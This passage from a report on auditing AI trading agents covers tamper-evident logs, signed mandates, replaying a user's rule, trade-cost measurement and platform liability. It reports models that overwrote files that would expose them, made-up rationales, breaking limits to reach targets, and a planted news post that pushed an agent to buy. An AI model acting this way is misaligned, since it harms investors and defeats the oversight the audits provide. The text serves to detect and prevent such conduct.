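Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that the record of an approval should name the exact action it covers, and that something outside the agent's control should write it. For a trade, that would mean recording the asset, the direction, the maximum size and the worst acceptable price. Without these details, a click on "yes, rebalance" could appear to authorise a sale of 0.02 bitcoin as easily as 0.002. Even a detailed record doesn't show that the user understood what they approved.

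### The trace kept by DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro shows that recording such a trace is practical when a tool trades real money. For each of 7.5 million decisions, its developers linked the user's settings and written strategy to the full prompt, the model's response and reasoning, the order, the results of the checks, the holdings and the outcome on the blockchain.

The settings and strategies were also on the blockchain, so neither the user nor the developers could secretly change an old mandate after a bad trade. The software read the latest version before each decision.

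Outsiders can check only part of this trace. The agents took roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, so about 96% of their decisions left no record there. The developers' own logs are the only evidence of why an agent waited or why the software rejected an order. Barton and colleagues acknowledge that the 99.9% settlement rate reported earlier also comes only from their internal data.

### Which records deserve the most trust?

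When records disagree, an auditor should trust the exchange's fills or the blockchain's transactions first, the bot's own log second and the agent's explanation last. This order depends on who wrote each record and who could have changed it. An independent exchange has no stake in whether the bot appears to have followed its instructions, and the bot's provider can't edit the exchange's records.

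Even the records at the top of the list have limits. If an exchange also supplies the bot, the same company writes both the exchange's records and the bot's, so the user may need a blockchain or bank record of deposits and withdrawals as a further check. Exchange screens can also be temporarily wrong, as when some Binance users saw balances of zero during the October 2025 crash. Fills show what happened in the account but don't include the reasons for it.

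An auditor usually has to rely on a bot's log to learn why it made a trade. Anyone with a rule-based bot's rules and market data can check an order by rerunning the rules on that data, but a language model's answers vary between runs, so the log has to record its original output.

Logs can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. When a model requested several actions in one reply, the program rejected the reply but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs were missing replies for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those logs suggested a gap.

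Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal such problems. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones.

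### Why an agent's reasons are weak evidence

In the test described earlier, models favoured coins with animal names while citing market data, which is why the agent's explanation should rank last. Barton and colleagues report similar patterns in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models.

The researchers could detect this preference because they saved enough of each situation to run it again with the names changed. Saved inputs can therefore be more useful than a long explanation.

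An agent's stated reasons for a trade are easier to check if they refer to evidence. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that an agent's account of a trade cite the order number and a fingerprint of the market data at that moment. If the account attributes a poor price to a wide gap between buying and selling prices, an auditor can look up whether the gap existed, but this doesn't show whether it caused the agent's decision.

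*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs the action a model proposes but not its chain of thought, partly because reasoning varies between model versions and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. For trading agents, this would discard useful clues. The DX team discovered the invented rules in its agents' sell decisions by reading their reasoning. A good compromise is to keep the reasoning where the provider allows it, but use it to find problems, not to settle disputes.

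### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A provider facing a complaint might be tempted to edit its log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and each new hash in the chain also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, record i is the current entry and h(i−1) is the previous hash. A toy version can multiply the previous hash by 7, add the dollar amount of the new trade, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

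| Record | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after tampering | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sell $120 | 23 | Sell $120 | 23 |
| 2 | Buy $50 | 17 | Buy $500 | 79 |
| 3 | Sell $80 | 5 | Sell $80 | 51 |

The original second hash is 7 × 23 + 50 = 211, which leaves 17 when divided by 97. Changing the second trade also changes the third hash, even though the third trade stays the same. With this toy function, a forger could easily find another amount that gives 17. Real hash functions produce outputs so long that nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

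The chain protects the user only if someone other than the provider holds a hash. Otherwise, the provider can change the second trade, recalculate the hashes and present 51 as the final one. But if it had already emailed the user the hash 5, the change would be obvious. *CLQT* (2026), a test system for portfolio agents, chains together the inputs and decisions of each round, and acknowledges that somebody could replace the whole store and recalculate the hashes.

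Bindschaedler and colleagues solve this by regularly posting a hash to a public blockchain. In their tests, a hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing only those to the final record, which had no later hash to check it against. It never detected a forked log, in which an operator shows different histories to different people. The full system, with published hashes, detected every kind of tampering they tried.

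### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. Dai and colleagues added one to a coding agent's software, then had the software falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its integrity check all 28 times.

Finding these errors requires reconciliation, which means checking one record against an independent one. The check must look for entries missing from either record. If a bot's log contains three sales and the exchange's record contains four, the log is missing a sale, even if all its hashes are valid. If the log contains a stop order that the exchange never received, the user had less protection than the log shows.

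If the exchange shows a sale that is missing from the bot's log, the bot might have made it, but the user might also have sold by hand, or a thief might have used the key. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a signed log contains three emails but the mail server shows four sent from a shared account. They conclude that nobody can tell who sent the fourth without another record. Giving each bot its own account or key avoids much of this uncertainty.

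Dai and colleagues tested comparing an agent's own log with a second log kept outside the agent's software. The second log recorded everything that passed between the software and the model, as well as the programs the software ran. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They also obtained the AI company's stored copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every copy matched the second log exactly.

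These were coding agents on short tasks. Trading agents are easier to check in one respect, because the exchange keeps an independent record of their orders. But the exchange doesn't record the prices in the prompt or most decisions to wait, so a second log of the model's inputs and outputs is still useful.

The records an auditor needs also depend on the claim being checked. One confirmed leveraged position disproves the claim that an agent never borrowed, but to support that claim, the auditor needs a complete record of every position from someone other than the bot's provider. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent could break a rule without changing any independent record, no sound test can confirm that it always followed the rule. For example, an auditor can't use a list of trades to confirm that an agent never read the customer's other accounts.

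### What can users get today?

Brokerage customers can get a good record of an agent's trades but much less about the decisions behind them. In June, Robinhood's instructions for outside agents said all orders would appear in the agent account's activity section and in the customer's history, and the agent could retrieve the status of past orders. The instructions did not mention any log of prompts, memory or reasons. Much of that material is with the AI company or on the customer's computer, so customers should save their conversations and date every change to the instructions they give the agent.

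Outside agents request quotes and balances through Robinhood's tools, so Robinhood could also give customers a record of each request and its response. Customers could then check whether an agent had received the correct price before it traded.

Crypto exchanges generally let customers download their orders, fills and fees. Many also let software attach its own label to an order. If a bot uses its decision number as the label, its log is much easier to match to the exchange's records. But the exchange won't know what the user's mandate was unless it also supplies the bot.

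Users of on-chain vaults can check completed transactions on the blockchain without asking the provider. Krystal's *Agent Interface*, a guide to a service whose agents manage such vaults, describes logs that show the action an agent attempted, how its execution went and the result. An attempt that failed before it was submitted to the blockchain may appear only in Krystal's logs.

People who build their own agents can record every field, but they have to set up the recording themselves. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse capture prompts and actions, which may be enough for an owner investigating their own bot. Their traces are weaker evidence in a dispute with someone else because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, these tools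 rely on the operator to cooperate. The owner should also store the log where the agent can't edit it, since some models in the experiments described earlier overwrote the files that would have exposed them.

### Signed mandates and proofs of what the model produced

A digital signature can show that a user approved a particular instruction and that nobody has changed it since. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a signed mandate that software can enforce. For example, the mandate could allow an agent to sell bitcoin until 31 December, up to $500 per order and $1,000 in total, with confirmation required above $200. A separate program that doesn't use a language model would check each order against these terms and then allow it, ask the user or block it.

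This would settle many arguments about what the user had authorised and turn part of the mandate into a hard limit. It couldn't enforce "avoid risky coins" unless the user supplied a list. An agent could still make terrible trades within the limits, and Racioppi acknowledges that the system restricts authority but can't supply judgement. The system also works only if the agent has no other route to the account, which would require the broker's cooperation. Mandato is still under construction and has no test results.

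Another proposal deals with providers who secretly replace a model or make its decisions themselves. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriTrade, a trading agent that attaches a proof to each decision. An outside service, called a notary, helps certify that the answer came from the named AI company's server and that the request followed the agent's published configuration, without seeing the contents. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds for a less private method that relied on secure hardware. That delay hardly matters for a monthly rebalancing, but it could be costly in a crash.

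An auditor could use the proof to catch a person who invented a trade and attributed it to the model. The proof would not show that the trade suited the user or that the price data was correct. The provider could also ask the model ten times and reveal only the answer it liked, or reuse an old proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and suggest secure timestamps to guard against reused proofs. To detect hidden answers, an auditor would need a complete count of the requests, perhaps from the AI company.

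### Privacy and storage

A complete trace contains a person's holdings, plans and habits. DX Terminal Pro made users' settings, strategies and trades public, and users knew this when they joined. This would be risky for an ordinary investor, because other traders could see an instruction to sell at a certain price and know when the order will come.

Publishing only hashes avoids most of this exposure. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so a user could show an auditor three disputed trades out of a thousand and keep the rest private. Destroying the keys later makes the entries unreadable, although whether this counts as deletion under privacy law depends on the circumstances. Hashing alone doesn't keep a short, predictable entry private. An amount below $1,000, for example, has only 100,000 possible values in cents, and a computer can try them all almost instantly.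 The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

Keeping these records takes little storage. An agent that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, which comes to 54 megabytes at the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. Full prompts need much more space. DX Terminal Pro processed about 9,300 tokens (pieces of words) per decision, which would be around 4 gigabytes a year for one such agent at four bytes per token. Most of the prompt repeats each time, so storing the fixed text once would reduce this considerably.

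Publishing the hashes more often costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain with one published hash per 100 entries. For this agent, that is about $2.40 a year, but somebody could rewrite up to eight hours of records before the next hash appeared. Publishing every 50 minutes would cost about $24 a year, or 1.4% of a $1,700 account. Emailing the latest hash to someone the provider doesn't control would cost nothing and give most users enough protection.

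## How can a user or auditor test whether a tool has diverged?

An auditor can find a divergence by comparing each of the tool's actions with what the mandate called for at the time. In a hypothetical account, the owner deposits $10,000 and tells an agent to keep 60% in bitcoin and 40% in a stablecoin, a coin meant to stay at one dollar. The owner also tells it to rebalance only when the split is 5 percentage points off target, use no leverage and trade at most once a day.

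The agent checks the account every hour. In 30 days it makes 46 trades averaging $2,000 each, at an average cost of 0.25%, or $230 in total. The account ends the month at $10,400, so the owner has no obvious reason to complain.

### Turning the mandate into clauses

The auditor first rewrites the instructions as clauses that a simple program can check.

| Clause | Test | What the owner's words left open |
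|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold only the two coins | Every fill is in bitcoin or the stablecoin | Which stablecoin |
| 2. Trade only when 5 points off | Bitcoin's share just before the order is 55% or less, or 65% or more | Whether exactly 5 points counts |
| 3. Return to the target | Bitcoin's share just after the order is between 59% and 61% | How close is close enough |
| 4. Use no leverage | The account has no loans or futures positions | Whether a future with full collateral counts |
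| 5. Trade at most once a day | No more than one order per calendar date | Which time zone, and whether an order filled in parts counts once |

The auditor should settle the open details before looking at the trades, or they could choose the reading that gives the result they want. If the owner's words don't settle a point, the auditor can run the test both ways. Here the time zone doesn't affect the main finding, because 46 trades in 30 days exceed a limit of one a day in any time zone.

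Some clauses are impossible to check. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) audited four agents run by their own company, Hygentra, in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*. They wanted to test whether the agents held positions for too long, but the records had no field for the maximum holding time, so they could only report how much holding times varied.

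### Matching the records and counting breaches

The auditor next checks the agent's log against the exchange's records. The records show 58 fills, because some orders filled in parts. Grouped by order number, the fills make 46 orders, and the agent's log has the same 46. The auditor then starts from the opening balances, applies every fill and fee, and checks that the result equals the closing balances. A gap would mean that a trade or transfer is missing. The auditor has to do this before any counting, because an incomplete log can make it look as if the agent followed its instructions more closely than it did.

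In this account, the trades came in pairs on 23 days. The agent bought or sold about $2,000 of bitcoin when bitcoin's share was already close to 60%, which pushed the share to about 80% or 40%. Later the same day, the agent reversed the trade. The first trade of each pair breaks clauses 2 and 3. The second passes both because it corrects a 20-point deviation from the target, but it breaks the daily limit.

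That makes 69 breaches in 46 trades, all following from 23 bad decisions. The auditor should report all three numbers, because a critic could quote only the breaches and the provider only the decisions. Enforcing clauses separately can also be dangerous. A program that enforced only the daily limit would have blocked each second trade, which was the correction, and left the account with 80% in bitcoin overnight.

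A plain program, rather than a language model, should count rule violations. *LiveMACE* (2026), a test for trading agents, uses a fixed rule checker to decide whether an agent broke a rule. A language model separately grades how well the agent recognised and reasoned about the rules.

Hygentra's audit covered 2,627 closed positions between February and August 2026, about four-fifths of them simulated. The most profitable agent had a limit of five open positions but held as many as seven, and stayed above the limit for 28 days. The only agent that lost money on average passed all five of the company's rule tests.

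An audit's verdict also depends on which rules it tests and how much deviation it allows. About 6% of the recorded positions (165) were in two coins that were not on the agents' declared list. Naja and colleagues disclose this, but none of their five tests covered the list, so these positions did not affect the verdicts. They also passed any agent if at least 95% of its losses by value fell within its declared stops, and the lowest score was 95.7%. That tolerance is reasonable for stop orders, which can fill at worse prices than planned, but a clause such as "no leverage" should allow no exceptions.

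### What one order really cost

The fee on a statement is only part of what a trade costs. *The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) named a fuller measure, which compares the real portfolio with an imaginary one that trades instantly and without cost once a decision is made. The imaginary trades take place at the midpoint between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers.

A strategy's paper returns can be much higher than the returns from actually trading it. *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) gives the example of Value Line, an investment newsletter whose paper portfolio returned 26.2% a year from 1979 to 1991. A real fund that made the same trades slightly later returned 16.1% a year. Over 12 years at those rates, $10,000 would grow to about $163,000 on paper and $60,000 in the fund.

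For a purchase, the calculation is:

shortfall = Σ qᵢ(pᵢ − p₀) + (Q − Σ qᵢ)(p₁ − p₀) + fees

Here Q is the amount the agent decided to buy, qᵢ and pᵢ are the amount and price of each fill, p₀ is the bid-ask midpoint when the agent made the decision, and p₁ is the price when it stopped trying to buy the rest.

In one of the 46 trades, the agent decides to buy 0.04 bitcoin when the midpoint is $50,000. By the time the order reaches the exchange, the midpoint is $50,020. The agent buys 0.03 bitcoin at $50,050, and the price moves past its limit before the rest can fill. It stops trying to buy the remaining 0.01 when the price is $50,200.

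| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.03 × $20 | $0.60 |
| Execution | 0.03 × $30 | $0.90 |
| Fee | 0.1% of $1,501.50 | $1.50 |
| Missed purchase | 0.01 × $200 | $2.00 |
| Total | 0.25% of $2,000 | $5.00 |

The statement would show only the $1.50. MathWorks' *Post-Trade Analysis Metrics Definitions* similarly divides costs into fixed, delay, execution and opportunity costs, which helps an auditor see what to fix. For example, a slow connection causes delay costs, and a thin order book raises execution costs.

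According to Hasbrouck (2015), a finance professor at New York University, the most common starting price is the midpoint between the bid and ask prices when the trader decided to trade or to send the order. If a provider records the decision only when the order leaves its system, the calculation leaves out any earlier delay.

Shortfall is also only an estimate of the true cost because, as Leinweber points out, nobody can observe what the price would have been without the trade. A single result may be mostly luck, since a purchase looks cheap if the price happens to fall after the decision. Shortfall also does not assess the decision to trade. This order has a respectable shortfall of 0.25% even though the mandate did not allow the order.

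### Replaying the rule

The auditor calculates what following the owner's rule would have cost by running it on the same hourly prices, with the same starting balances and the same 0.25% charge. The rule produces three trades averaging $600, which cost $4.50 in total. The agent therefore spent $225.50 more than necessary, or about 2.3% of the account in one month.

The replay depends on assumptions, such as how often it checks the account. If it checked once a day instead of every hour, it might make two trades or four, but its cost would still be only about $3 or $6, far less than $230.

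In this example, the replayed account ends the month at $10,260. The disobedient agent's account ends $140 higher even after its extra costs, so its unauthorised trades must have gained about $365 before costs. A $2,000 purchase that rises 3.5% earns $70, so about five lucky trades like this would be enough.

A replay is much harder when the mandate leaves the agent real choices. Barton and colleagues note that several different trades can satisfy the same qualitative strategy, so a different choice is not necessarily wrong. For an instruction like "buy promising small companies", the auditor could define a range of acceptable actions, perhaps with a maximum company size and a minimum number of holdings, and count only trades outside that range as divergence.

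### Do the departures favour the provider?

Suppose the exchange pays the agent's supplier a fifth of its 0.1% fee. The supplier earns $18.40 from the month's trading, compared with $0.36 if the agent had followed the rule. This gives the supplier a motive for the extra trading, but it would also have earned more if the agent had traded too much through carelessness.

The agent checked the account 720 times, and the replayed rule called for a trade at only three of those checks. It therefore had 717 chances to make an unneeded trade and three to miss a needed one. Even a neutral but careless agent would mostly make unneeded trades, which pay the provider, rather than err equally in both directions.

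A better test changes the provider's interest and keeps everything else the same. The auditor could run the agent in two sets of paper accounts, which use live prices but no real money, with one set on an exchange that pays the provider and the other on an exchange that doesn't. If the agent trades much less on the second exchange, the payment is probably influencing the design. If it trades equally often on both, the auditor can't rule out a conflict, because the provider may have written one set of instructions for every exchange.

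A robo-adviser's cash allocation has to be tested differently, because the client has given no rule to replay. The auditor can instead use the provider's own description of its method. If the provider says that an investment model sets the cash level, the auditor can ask to rerun the model with the provider's income from cash set to zero. If the rerun gives 5% and clients actually hold 12%, the provider has to explain the other seven percentage points, or $3,500 in a $50,000 account.

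Outsiders rarely get access to the model, but they can record the cash share over time and see whether it rises when the provider's bank earns more on cash. A rise would be weak evidence of divergence, because higher interest rates may also make cash more attractive to the client. Comparing the cash share with that of robo-advisers that don't own a bank would help. The SEC had much stronger evidence in the Schwab case, because the company's own analyses showed that the cash would usually hurt clients.

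### Matched orders

An auditor can isolate a broker's effect on prices by placing the same order through several brokers at the same moment. For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues opened six accounts at five US brokers and placed about 85,000 simultaneous orders worth $16 million from December 2021 to June 2022.

The researchers traded 128 stocks chosen to cover a wide range of prices, sizes, volatility and liquidity, plus some popular ones. Most orders were for about $100. They bought each stock, sold it about 30 minutes later, and randomised which broker received its order first. They then subtracted the movement of the midpoint so that the result measured only the cost of trading.

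| Account | Payment the broker received for orders (cents per share) | Cost of buying and selling, without commission |
|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.099 | 0.072% |
| E*Trade | 0.180 | 0.197% |
| Fidelity | 0 | 0.234% |
| Robinhood | 0.215 | 0.314% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | Not available | 0.444% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 0 | 0.462% |

At these rates, buying and selling $2,000 of stock would cost $1.44 in the cheapest account and $9.24 in the most expensive. The order in which trades were placed made no meaningful difference, and larger trades of up to $5,000 gave similar results.

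Payment for order flow was not the main reason the accounts received different prices. The most expensive account received no such payment, while the cheapest did. The payments were only a fraction of a cent per share, but the prices differed by up to about five cents.

The researchers then obtained records of which trading firm had filled each order. The price gap between TD Ameritrade and Robinhood was just as large when both orders had gone to the same firm, so the firms were giving different brokers different prices for the same trade. Schwarz and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these prices depend on the kind of customers a broker has, because some customers' orders are less profitable to fill. An auditor who had looked only at the price differences and blamed the payments for them would have been wrong.

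Competition doesn't seem to remove the differences. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) studied 150,000 trades and found that many brokers kept sending orders to the more expensive firms. In a simulation, choosing firms by their past prices cut trading costs by 34%.

Costs differ much more between crypto platforms. In Frankfurt School's *Total Costs in Crypto Trading for Retail Investors* (2026), researchers bought six cryptocurrencies and immediately sold them, 432 times in all, through nine providers' apps in Germany. The average cost ranged from 0.53% to 6.45%.

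*Pricing Transparency in European Crypto Trading* (Maume, Rihacek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range with 50 purchases and sales of €100 on six platforms. Coinbase was the most expensive at 7.49%, and its published fee accounted for only about 40% of the cost. Its fixed charge of €2.99 exaggerates its disadvantage on small trades, and the professional versions of Coinbase and Kraken would have been much cheaper. Bitvavo, the cheapest platform, cooperated on the project but had no influence on the analysis.

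Differences this large make a small audit worthwhile. Maume and colleagues needed only 13 round trips to establish that Bitvavo's average cost was probably between 0.47% and 0.69%. The owner of the invented account could place $100 orders at another exchange at the same time as the agent's orders and compare the prices.

Testing a tool is harder because crypto has no official best price across exchanges. *Crypto-asset Retail Trading Frictions* (LeCompte, 2026) describes how one group of researchers got around this by combining quotes from Coinbase, Kraken and Crypto.com into their own reference price.

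### Sorting departures by cause

The auditor then looks for the first point at which each of the 23 bad decisions in the invented account went wrong. Did the mandate in force permit the trade? Was the data correct? Had anyone else added text to the prompt? Did the software send the order the model chose?

| Days | What the records show | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | The provider's prompt tells the agent to look for a profitable trade at every check | Provider |
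| 3 | The prompt and data are sound, but the agent treats a 2-point gap as more than 5 | Model |
| 1 | The owner had typed "buy if it drops hard today" | User's wording |
| 1 | A planted post in the news feed told agents to buy at once | Outsider |

To test whether a suspicious sentence in the prompt caused the trades, the auditor reruns each of the 18 saved prompts ten times with the sentence and ten times without it. The agent trades in 150 of the 180 runs with the sentence and in six of the 180 without it. This is strong evidence that the provider's wording caused the trades, but it doesn't show whether the provider wanted the extra fees or just wrote a poor prompt.

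Asking the agent why it traded is a poor way to test whether it has diverged. *Agentic Trading* warns that a model can invent a strategic reason for a random failure.

The categories can overlap. The planted post worked only because the provider let it into the prompt and the model followed it. The day with the owner's message may not be a divergence if the owner meant the message as an exception. Recording the first failure and anything that should have stopped it is more useful than forcing every case into one category.

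Some failures don't involve the model's judgement. For nearly two weeks in August, Hygentra's software didn't carry out its agents' stop-loss and profit-taking orders because someone had switched off a setting while moving the system to new infrastructure. Anyone who looked only at the larger losses might have blamed the agents.

### Why returns reveal so little

Many users would check only whether the agent earned less than it should have, which can take years to establish. For example, an agent with a looser mandate might have a daily return that differs from its benchmark's with a standard deviation of 2%. That variation would obscure a flaw that costs 0.1% a day on average.

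After n days, the standard error of the average difference is 2%/√n, which measures how far luck is likely to move that average. A common rule is to take a difference seriously only when it is at least two standard errors. The flaw reaches two standard errors when 0.1% = 2 × 2%/√n, which gives √n = 40 and n = 1,600 days, or more than four years.

Even then, the auditor would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the flaw, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Reaching an 80% chance would take around 3,200 days. The flaw's effect compounds during the test, and after 1,600 days the account would hold only about a fifth as much as the benchmark.

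A closer benchmark shortens the wait. If the daily differences had a standard deviation of 0.2%, the same flaw would reach two standard errors after 16 days, because cutting the noise to a tenth cuts the time needed to a hundredth. A replay of the owner's own rule is therefore far more useful than a general market index, and matched orders can expose small costs quickly for the same reason.

A user or auditor can check for breaches right away. In the invented account, the second trade on the first day broke the daily limit, and anyone who looked at the fills would have seen it.

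### How the DX group avoids fooling itself

Barton and colleagues drew up 17 rules for analysing trading agents, each adopted after a retraction or failed claim. The first is to treat the day rather than the trade as the unit of evidence, because trades on the same day share the same market. The 46 trades in the invented account therefore provide at most 23 days of evidence about the agent's skill.

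Another rule is to run identical copies before comparing different versions, and to treat any difference smaller than the gap between the copies as noise. A user could run two paper-trading accounts with the same settings for a month. If the accounts finish $300 apart, a $200 improvement after changing the prompt is very weak evidence that the change helped.

An auditor who replays a rule should try several starting times and report the full range of results, because changing the schedule by 15 minutes turned a profit into a loss in the lab's tests.

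Several of the rules guard against choosing a convenient analysis. The lab once tested 35 overlapping definitions of a trading pattern and found one that seemed profitable, about as many as chance would produce. It also checked one result repeatedly as data came in. The p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Someone who stopped at the first or last of these would have reported a discovery. Testers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what to test and when, or by reporting every version.

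The figures also have to be comparable. The lab's fee went from 4.5 basis points per trade to 14.5 and then 5.5, so agents from the middle period would have looked worse even if they made the same trades. Counting only closed positions can also mislead, because an agent that sells its winners and keeps its losers will look successful until it sells the losers.

The lab also prefers to measure agents' choices before their profits, because a change in which coins they buy can show up within a day, while a change in profits takes weeks to confirm. Their choices are usually more relevant, too, for a user who wants to know whether an agent is following instructions.

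### Checks before an agent trades real money

A user can catch many problems by running the tool in a paper (simulated) trading account. A quiet week of ordinary trading isn't enough, because it may never test the rules that matter. Naja and colleagues recommend including tasks with known answers, traps and broken data in the test.

The owner of the invented account could plant a message in the news feed that says to buy a third coin, supply a bitcoin price 60% too low, or ask the agent to double its money by Friday while keeping the other rules in place. The last test matters because some models refuse a direct order to break a limit but break it to reach a target. The owner could also delete an instruction and restart the agent to see whether it still follows that instruction and whether it remembers what it owns.

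Passing a few tests doesn't prove much. An agent that breaks its rules in 10% of such situations still has about a 12% chance of passing 20 independent tests. As a rough guide, n clean tests can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, which is 15% for 20 tests and 1% for 300. The user should repeat the tests after the provider changes the model or prompt.

Hard limits need to be tested as well as set. DX Terminal Pro let users cap each trade at anywhere from 5% to 100% of the account, and slippage at 0.1% to 50%, according to Barton and colleagues. A user who set both limits to the highest values would have had almost no protection. In the invented account, a cap of $800 per order would have blocked the typical $2,000 trade but allowed the $600 trades that the rule required. The owner can test the cap by asking for a $900 trade and checking that the exchange rejects it.

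After that, a small live account is a sensible next step, because paper accounts often leave out slippage and some other costs.

### Alerts, loss limits and the stop button

Once the agent is trading, alerts should come from the exchange's data, not from the agent's own reports. The owner of the invented account could ask for an alert whenever the agent trades twice in a day, bitcoin's share goes outside 50–70%, or the month's trading costs pass $10. The first two alerts would have gone off on the first day, when the agent had spent about $10 rather than $230.

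A lack of alerts doesn't prove that a tool is following its instructions. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) eliminated every alert in its simulations by blocking the orders that triggered them, which also stopped one model from completing some of its trades.

A program can also screen the agent's orders before they reach the exchange. Barton and colleagues tested this on past DXAP positions, of which 205 had ended in liquidation. They had a small language model read the same text as the trading agent and used the model's internal activity to decide which 10% of orders to flag. This caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a system that used 25 simpler features.

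The improvement is modest, and the researchers call it provisional. The check would still have missed 134 liquidations, and about eight in nine of its warnings would have been false alarms. It detected no extra sign of danger until it processed the order itself, so it could not have warned the user any earlier. Flagged orders could wait for the user's approval or go through at a smaller size. For an owner who wants no leverage, a hard limit that rejects every leveraged order is simpler.

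Loss limits need to suit the strategy. If the owner tells the agent to stop when the account falls 10%, a 17% drop in bitcoin will trigger the limit even if the agent has followed every rule. A second limit, based on the gap between the account's value and a replay of the rule, would be better at detecting divergence. An agent that follows the rule should stay within a few dollars of the replay, so a gap of $100 in either direction would be good reason to pause it. An ordinary loss limit is still worth having for people who can't afford a large fall, whatever its cause.

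The owner also needs to know what the stop button does. DX Terminal Pro had separate controls for pausing an agent and for selling its holdings in an emergency, and both worked outside the model. On another service, "stop" might prevent new decisions but leave earlier orders waiting at the exchange. It might also cancel the protective orders on positions that stay open.

The safest way to test the stop button is to press it in a small live account with one open position and one waiting order. The owner should check on the exchange's own screen what happened to each, then wait past the agent's next scheduled decision to confirm that no new order appears. The owner should also practise cancelling the agent's key at the exchange, because that works even if the provider's app is down.

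## Who must monitor these tools, and who bears the loss?

A stop button can't undo a trade an agent has already made. Suppose a customer with $5,000 in an agent account asks for $200 of a stock that costs $20 a share. The agent confuses dollars with shares and buys 200 shares for $4,000. By the time the customer notices, the price has fallen to $17. The account has lost $600, whereas a correct purchase would have lost $30, so the mistake cost $570.

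Finder compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five leave this kind of loss with the customer. The law is less settled because the duties of US brokers and advisers depend on who gave the advice, and it is often unclear whether an AI agent's choices count as anyone's advice.

### What the platforms promise

| Service | What the company checks | Main safeguard for the customer |
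|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | It does not supervise, monitor or audit the agent | A separate account, which the customer can disconnect |
| Public | It shows the customer a plan to confirm | Pausing or ending the plan |
| SoFi's Composer | It does not monitor individual investments unless it agrees to in writing | Fixed rules, which the customer can test first |
| Coinbase | It screens payments for suspicious transactions | An isolated portfolio, if the customer chooses one |
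| Webull, hosted connection | It requires confirmation of every order | Rejecting the order in Webull's app |

Public claims much more in its advertising than it promises in its contract. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* quotes the company's launch claim that "your Agent only ever does what you tell it to do". In its *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, Public does not promise that the service will work as intended. Customers must promptly review completed trades, which Public will not cancel or reverse. If a trade is wrong, they should tell support and must act immediately to limit the loss.

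Public also excludes damages related to the agent's output and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a customer who had paid $5 a month could recover at most $60 of the $570, and one who had paid nothing could not recover any of it. These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

Composer's *Terms of Service*, which predate SoFi's purchase of the company, also exclude liability for trading losses. According to BNN Bloomberg (2026), SoFi customers can now use thousands of strategies created by other users. Under Composer's terms, making a strategy available is not a recommendation, so a customer who copies a bad one would have little claim against the company.

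Coinbase compared its product to giving an agent a gift card instead of a bank account, as quoted in BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Opens Crypto Trading to AI Agents Through New Tool*. The comparison holds only when the agent is limited to an isolated portfolio, because customers can also let it use their main balance. Coinbase screens payments for suspicious transfers, but this wouldn't detect an ordinary purchase of the wrong size.

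Webull's hosted connection can't complete an order until the customer confirms it in the company's app, which gives the customer a chance to catch a mistake. Customers choose which accounts to connect, and these can include a retirement account.

Webull also supplies software that runs on customers' own computers and can place orders directly. Its default cap of $10,000 per order would have allowed the $4,000 purchase. A customer can lower the cap and restrict the agent to a list of stocks, but there is no list by default. The software logs every order, but it saves the log to a file only if the customer sets one up.

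US exchanges can cancel a clearly erroneous share trade, but only if its price was far from the market price. The 200 shares sold at the market price, so the purchase would stand.

### Robinhood's outside and in-app agents

Robinhood tells customers that it does not control outside agents and that customers assume all risk for the orders. But when it launched the service, it said its support team could review exactly what a customer had asked an agent to do, see what the agent did and help resolve disputes. Robinhood can see the order, but an instruction typed into another company's chatbot ordinarily stays with that company, so support may not have a copy. Robinhood's offer to help resolve disputes also doesn't commit it to repaying losses.

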